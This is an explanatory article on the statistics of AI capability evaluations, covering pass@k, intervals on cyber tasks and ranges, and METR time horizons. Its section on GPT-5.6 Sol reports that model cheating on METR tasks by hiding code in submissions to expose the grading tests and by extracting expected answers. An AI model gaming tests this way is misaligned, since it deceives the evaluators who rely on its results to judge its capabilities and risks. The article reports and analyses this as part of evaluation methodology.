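pass@5 = 1 − 21/252 = 91.7%

Putting the observed 30% into 1 − (1 − x)⁵ gives 83.2% instead. That would be correct if 30% were the true rate, but 30% is only an estimate, and because the formula is curved, errors in the estimate lower the result on average. The formula with combinations avoids this bias. If the true rate is 30%, its pass@5 estimates average 83.2% over many sets of ten attempts. Individual estimates are still noisy. Two successes would have given 77.8%, and four 97.6%.

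Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of Cybench's 40 tasks. It solves 12 tasks every time, 10 tasks three times out of ten, and the other 18 never. Three of the unsolved tasks don't run properly on the developer's machines, so the developer leaves them out.

| Measure | All 40 tasks | Without the three faulty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 37.5% | 40.5% |
| Pass@5 | 52.9% | 57.2% |
| Pass@10 | 55.0% | 59.5% |

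The developer could honestly report 59.5% and a government institute 37.5%, both from the same 400 attempts. If the developer had promised safeguards at a score of 50%, the two results would fall on opposite sides of that threshold. A table of the number of successes on each task would let readers convert one score into the other.

Gaps of this size are realistic. In the joint exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others. If it solved those tasks half the time on average, its pass@1 of about 57% would correspond to a pass@10 of about 85%.

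Pass@k is more relevant when an attacker can retry freely, for instance while studying a copy of a program on their own computer, and pass@1 is more relevant when a failed attempt would alert the system's defenders.

One institute's scores for the same model can differ between reports. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) gives Anthropic's model a 73% success rate on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* cites a later evaluation by the institute that puts Mythos Preview at 68.6% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 71.4%. All four scores in the later evaluation fit whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would be five attempts at each of 21 tasks.

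If the April score also came from 105 attempts, the two results for Mythos Preview differ by five successes, or 4.8 points. The standard error of that difference is at most 6.3 points, so either chance or a change in the tasks could explain it. On the same assumption, GPT-5.5's lead over Mythos Preview is three successes out of 105, which is too few to rank the models.

### Scores close to 100%

By 2026 the best models were solving nearly everything in some sets of narrow cyber tasks. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks in the institute's narrow suite on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once the institute removed the limit of 2.5 million tokens. Irregular, an outside evaluator, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that OpenAI's newer model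 averaged 100% on two groups of tasks, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%.

A perfect score on 40 tasks has a 95% interval from 91.2% to 100%, by either the Wilson or the Clopper–Pearson method. The interval is narrow in percentage points, but the true failure rate could be nearly 9% or only 0.1%. A model with a true score of 95% gets all 40 tasks right 13% of the time, and one with a true score of 99% does so 67% of the time. When both get a perfect score, the test doesn't show that one fails five times as often as the other.

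A perfect pass@k is weaker evidence still. A model that solves each task on half its attempts, for a pass@1 of 50%, has a 99.9% chance of solving any one task at least once in ten attempts. It would therefore get a pass@10 of 100% on a 40-task test about 96% of the time.

The token limit also matters more for recent models. Seah and colleagues found almost no benefit beyond 2.5 million tokens, but their models could solve only about a tenth of Cybench. The AI Security Institute keeps the same limit for recent models partly to hold scores down, because without it the models succeed too often for the institute to measure how long a task they can handle.

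### Three completions in ten, then six

The institute also builds cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a long attack. In "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company's network and must complete 32 steps to take it over. The institute estimates that this would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts of up to 100 million tokens each. In May the institute reported that a newer checkpoint of the same model had finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

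The Wilson interval is 11% to 60% for 3 out of 10 and 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.37 for the difference. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, a gap of at least three completions would occur in more than a third of such comparisons. The doubled success rate is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint is better.

A second range, "Cooling Tower", supports the institute's view that it is. The earlier checkpoint could not complete this range, while the newer one finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. If the earlier checkpoint also had ten attempts, an exact test combining both ranges gives a p-value of about 0.07. With "The Last Ones" alone, distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60% with 80% power would take about 40 attempts by each checkpoint.

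The cost of that many attempts is modest for some models. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts the cost of a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400.

GPT-5.5 has two published results on this range. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported the institute's first figure, 2 completions in 10, and the institute's later post gives 3 in 10 without explaining the change. Chance is enough to explain a difference of one completion if the institute made ten new attempts, but if both figures describe the same ten, someone has reclassified one of them.

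Large differences between attempts are not peculiar to this range. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tests models on several simulated networks, also reports high run-to-run variance.

### Counting steps

The average number of steps completed carries more information than the number of completions, because it separates an attempt that stops at step 30 from one that stops at step 3. Over ten attempts each, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps in April and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Mythos Preview completed three attempts and Opus 4.6 completed none, a difference with a p-value of 0.21 on Fisher's test.

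To test the gap in steps, we need to know how much the attempts varied. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in total, 96 of them in its three finished attempts. The other seven averaged about 18 steps, so the standard deviation across all ten was at least 6.9. If it was 7 for both models, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 steps, and the six-step gap has a p-value of 0.07. This is stronger evidence of a difference than the completions provide, but the p-value is still above the usual 5% threshold.

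Mythos Preview's seven unfinished attempts averaged only about two more steps than Opus 4.6 did, so most of its lead comes from the three attempts it finished.

Step counts are more useful for weaker models. In July the AI Security Institute reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5. Neither Claude model has finished the attack, so a count of completions would show no difference between them.

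The steps within an attempt are not independent, because a model that gets stuck at step 11 never gets to try step 12. If an evaluator treated Mythos Preview's ten attempts as 320 separate steps, the binomial formula would give a standard error of 0.8 steps. The standard error calculated from the ten attempts is at least 2.2 steps. The institute warns that a model may get stuck because it lacks cyber skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going. On "Cooling Tower", which is about attacking industrial equipment, the earlier Mythos Preview got stuck in the sections with ordinary office computers, so we can infer little from its failure about its skill with industrial systems.

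Evaluators can also count progress in different ways. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes scoring "The Last Ones" by nine milestones, each covering several steps. A model that has completed half the steps may therefore not have completed half the milestones.

The institute's charts show the average number of steps with a shaded band from the worst attempt to the best. This band tends to widen as attempts are added, unlike a confidence interval, which narrows. If scores follow a bell curve, five attempts typically span 2.3 standard deviations and 15 span about 3.5. In the April chart, three models have 15 attempts up to 10 million tokens and only 5 beyond that, so their bands may narrow at that point just because there are fewer attempts.

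### Ten failures in a row

A model that fails all ten attempts may still succeed fairly often. If its true success rate is 30%, the chance of ten straight failures is 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%. The two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for 0 out of 10 extends to 30.8%, so it doesn't exclude 30%. An evaluator who cares only about the upper limit can use a one-sided 95% limit, which is 25.9%.

To rule out a true rate of x at the one-sided 95% level, the evaluator needs n straight failures, where

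(1 − x)ⁿ < 0.05

| True success rate to rule out | Straight failures needed, one-sided | Straight failures needed, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 11 |
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |

For small rates, the one-sided limit after n failures is close to 3/n, which is easy to work out without a computer.

A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 60% chance of failing all ten attempts, but a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Ten failures are therefore a poor reason to leave out safeguards if an attacker can keep trying.

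The bound also applies only to the test's conditions. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, and the institute expects it would have gone further with more. Fifty-nine failures at that limit would not rule out frequent success at a higher one.

### What one success establishes

A single genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but not how often it will. When Mythos Preview first finished "The Last Ones", it showed that a model could carry out the whole attack under those conditions, and its seven failures in ten attempts don't change that. An outsider who then got 0 out of 10 would not contradict this claim. With the same setup, that result wouldn't clearly contradict the 30% rate either, because Fisher's test comparing 3 out of 10 with 0 out of 10 gives a p-value of 0.21.

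However, the success has to be genuine and the conditions have to be as stated. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) reports results on a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to compromise. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while an infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

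A score of 12 out of 12 has a Clopper–Pearson interval from 73.5% to 100%. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol, because Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.002 even if that model had only three attempts.

But a configuration error had given the models more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended, although they had no login credentials. The 12 successes show that GPT-6.2 Astra can complete the range from that starting point, but not that it could have done so from the intended one.

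According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), the institute considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. But the simulated network had no human defenders and the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which make the models look stronger than they would be in practice.

### From one network to others

Ten attempts at "The Last Ones" are ten runs of a test with one item. They help to estimate how often the model succeeds on that network, but not how much its success rate varies between networks. In Miller's formula n is 1, so more attempts do not reduce the contribution of Var(x). If success rates were spread evenly between 0% and 100% across networks, the standard error for the model's average rate on all of them would be √(1/12 + 1/60), or 32 points, with ten attempts, and 29 points with unlimited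 attempts.

The AI Security Institute treats its few ranges as weaker evidence than its 70 narrow tasks when it judges how far open-weight models are behind closed ones. GLM-5.2 trailed by about four months on the narrow tasks and by almost seven on "The Last Ones". With so few ranges, we can't tell whether open models are really worse at long attacks or whether these ranges happen to include steps that GLM-5.2 is bad at.

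Defended networks may differ even more from the ones the institute has used. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alerts. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), which used several sets of simulated networks, AI attackers succeeded at rates of 41% to 100% on undefended networks, but only 0% to 55% when other AI agents were defending them. In one scenario with 15 machines, a defender based on Opus 4.6 stopped the attacker from compromising any. In another, it tripled the time the attacker needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%.

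## METR's time horizons and their wide intervals

The AI Security Institute estimates that its 32-step network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses human times like this to score models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Kwa and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and estimated a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

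The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long a model spends working on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they solve.

### From human times to a horizon

METR's task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to complete the tasks as quickly as they can, and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no successful human time for a task, a researcher estimates its length.

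The AI model makes six to eight attempts at most tasks, and each attempt is a pass or a fail. METR (2026) sets out the formula in a March post on its modelling assumptions. It can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to each model's results, giving less weight to each task in a large family. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% horizon, h/4^(1/β).

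Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, so its β is about 0.59. On this curve, it would succeed on 81% of one-hour tasks and 37% of 30-hour tasks.

METR calculates the interval with a bootstrap that resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. METR then refits the curve to each resampled dataset, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval.

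| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper limit ÷ lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours | 6.5 |

The first two rows come from METR (2026), the January announcement of Time Horizon 1.1, and the third comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. The interval for Mythos Preview is proportionally narrower, but METR gives only a minimum for the model's horizon and calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

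### Too few long tasks

With a slope of 0.59, doubling a model's horizon raises its success rate on tasks near the old horizon only from 50% to 60%. The suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more. If a model solves half of them, the standard error is √(0.25/31), or 9 points, so the 10-point gain from doubling the horizon is barely more than one standard error. A 95% interval based on those tasks alone would extend a factor of about 3.4 above and below the estimated horizon. The published interval for Opus 4.6 has almost the same total width, partly by luck, because the real calculation also uses the shorter tasks and accounts for task families.

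Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. For a model with a horizon in that range, the upper limit of the interval depends on extending the curve past the longest task.

More attempts at the same tasks would hardly narrow the interval. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it had an even chance on every task in the mixed third. By Miller's decomposition, the variance due to chance in a single attempt is then 1/12, and the variance between tasks is 1/6. With six attempts per task, the total is 1/6 + 1/72, or 0.181. Unlimited attempts would remove only the 1/72 and reduce the standard error by 4%, while doubling the number of independent tasks would reduce it by 29%.

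By the same figures, a re-run on the same tasks has a standard error of √(1/72), a little over a quarter of the √0.181 for a fresh set of tasks. METR says its intervals overstate the variation between runs for this reason. For most of the models above, two measurements on the same tasks should usually agree to within 30% or 40%, even though the published limits are a factor of four or more apart.

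### METR's re-measurements

METR remeasured several models in January 2026, after enlarging the suite and switching from Vivaria, its own testing software, to the AI Security Institute's Inspect. The table gives horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |
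| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |

The estimated time horizon for Opus 4.5 rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes, a tiny change compared with the width of either interval. Six of the seven new estimates lie inside the old intervals. The seventh, for the November 2023 version of GPT-4, is just below its old lower limit.

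This is a lenient test, because the two suites share most of their tasks. METR kept 155 of the original 170 tasks but revised 53 of those. If the tasks were independent and counted equally, the change for GPT-5 would be about 1.9 standard errors if all 155 are treated as shared, or 1.2 if only the 102 unrevised ones are, so it could be due to chance. The same calculation gives 2.3 to 3.5 standard errors for the November 2023 GPT-4, which is hard to attribute to chance in the selection of tasks.

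METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Estimated horizons rose for recent models and fell for older ones, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. An evaluator who compared scores from the two suites would be measuring this shift as well as the model.

The change of software is closer to a true re-run. METR tested five models on the old tasks with both programs:

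| Model | Vivaria | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes |

METR compared success rates task by task, and this paired test found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. Checking only the intervals would miss this, because they overlap heavily in every pair. METR attributes the difference to the prompts and tools around the model. On the new suite, o3's horizon was 116 minutes with one program and 119 with the other, so whatever had favoured Vivaria no longer affected o3's horizon much.

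Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon changed more than o3's, but its average success rate did not differ significantly. The two measures can diverge because results on tasks of different lengths affect the fitted curve differently. Outsiders comparing two horizons should therefore look at the task results before explaining a gap in hours.

### A modelling error and other choices

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The software had been subtracting a penalty that grew with the square of β, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

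For Opus 4.5, the lower limit of the January interval is 47% below the estimate, so a 20% cut would stay well inside the interval. Such a cut still wouldn't be sampling noise, because the model's answers hadn't changed. The bootstrap couldn't have revealed the error because it fitted the same flawed curve to every resampled dataset. Repeating the whole experiment with METR's old code would have reproduced the mistake. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can look for such errors without running a model.

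Other choices have larger effects. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that take people less than 15 minutes, and those failures make the fitted curve shallower. When METR changed them all to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its results had improved, because the steeper curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

METR also tried giving every model the same slope. This version predicted results on unseen task families better than the others METR tried, and its figures imply a horizon of about 8.4 hours for Opus 4.6.

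About 15% of the tasks are public. Leaving them out changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it cuts Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from removing the suite's five machine-learning research tasks, which METR took from the RE-Bench benchmark. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one that Opus 4.5 never completed. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop just shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

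The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. Only five of the 31 longest tasks in January had measured human times. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that METR's data listed the easy version of one of the contributor's tasks at 18 hours and the hard version at 10 hours.

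Random errors in the task times probably exaggerate the highest horizons, because the tasks that look longest tend to have overestimated times. METR estimated the size of this effect by adding extra noise to the times and extrapolating the change in horizon back to zero noise. The adjustment lowered Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, or to 5 hours 20 minutes with only the private tasks. The second figure is almost exactly the lower limit of the model's published interval. METR warns against relying on these numbers because it can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

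An outside analysis, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that horizons also rise, by 28% to 47%, when the human times account for failed attempts. METR uses only the successful times, so a task that defeats most people can look short if one person finishes it quickly. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. None of these variations changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the growth rate.

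### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different time horizons from one set of attempts (METR, 2026). The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the tests that would grade its work. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer.

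| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, while the upper limit of the first interval is only 3.5 times its estimate. The choice of scoring rule therefore changed the result much more than METR's interval allows for the choice of tasks and random variation between attempts. The bootstrap can't account for the choice of rule because it uses attempts already marked as passes or fails.

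The curve is so sensitive because the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. With the slope for Opus 4.6, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would solve 45% of 16-hour tasks, and one with a horizon of 270 hours would solve 84%. Changing the result of about four in ten attempts at such tasks would be enough to move the estimate from one horizon to the other.

None of the three rules shows what the model could do without cheating. Counting cheating as failure underestimates the model if it could have solved some of those tasks properly. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the upper limit rose to more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them also favours the model if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't otherwise solve. Counting cheating as success is reasonable for measuring how well a model exploits a flawed test,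 but not for measuring software skill. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model wasn't significantly beyond the state of the art.

An outsider's re-run could disagree even under the same rule for scoring cheating. METR searches for cheating with language models, with keywords and by hand, and human reviewers decide the flagged cases. An evaluator who missed more cheating would record more successes and a longer horizon. METR also thinks the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats. To compare two horizons, readers need the number of flagged attempts on each task and the results under more than one rule.

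### What METR and its critics dispute

METR accepts much of the criticism of its precision. One of the original paper's main authors says in a post on the method's limitations that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026). METR also says its two-hour tasks are closer to two hours' work for a new hire than for someone who already knows the project.

The most serious objection to a reported horizon is that a handful of tasks decides the result. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the best models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range with only 14 tasks in METR's original data. The task topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's score, perhaps unintentionally, by training on similar problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but on none lasting two to four, and the fitted curve put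 its horizon at 59 minutes. The larger suite reduces this problem for models at that level, but the problem has reappeared at longer horizons, where the estimate for Opus 4.6 is sensitive to five research tasks.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions the assumption that difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human completion time. His analysis of 228 tasks and 26 models allows it to rise unevenly. He finds that difficulty for AI hardly increases across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, so raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Between 2 and 30 minutes, a small change in a model's results can therefore change its horizon a lot. This may partly explain why the GPT-4 estimates fell so much in January.

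Critics also complain about the harness. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* objects that METR doesn't test models in Claude Code or Codex, the developers' own coding agents, where much of the practical improvement of 2025 took place. METR now lists both among the harnesses it can choose for an evaluation. That answers the objection in principle, but it also means two published horizons may come from different harnesses.

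People also disagree about how well METR's horizons reflect AI performance on real work. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on actual research tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Reproducing METR's number exactly wouldn't settle this, because both sides could already agree on the test result.

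METR released new measurements on 20 November 2026, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take humans much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Longer tasks address the main cause of the wide intervals, but estimating how long they take humans introduces other errors.

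The open-ended tasks also need human judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. An outsider who repeated that task would need other judges, so a different result could come from the judges as easily as from the model.
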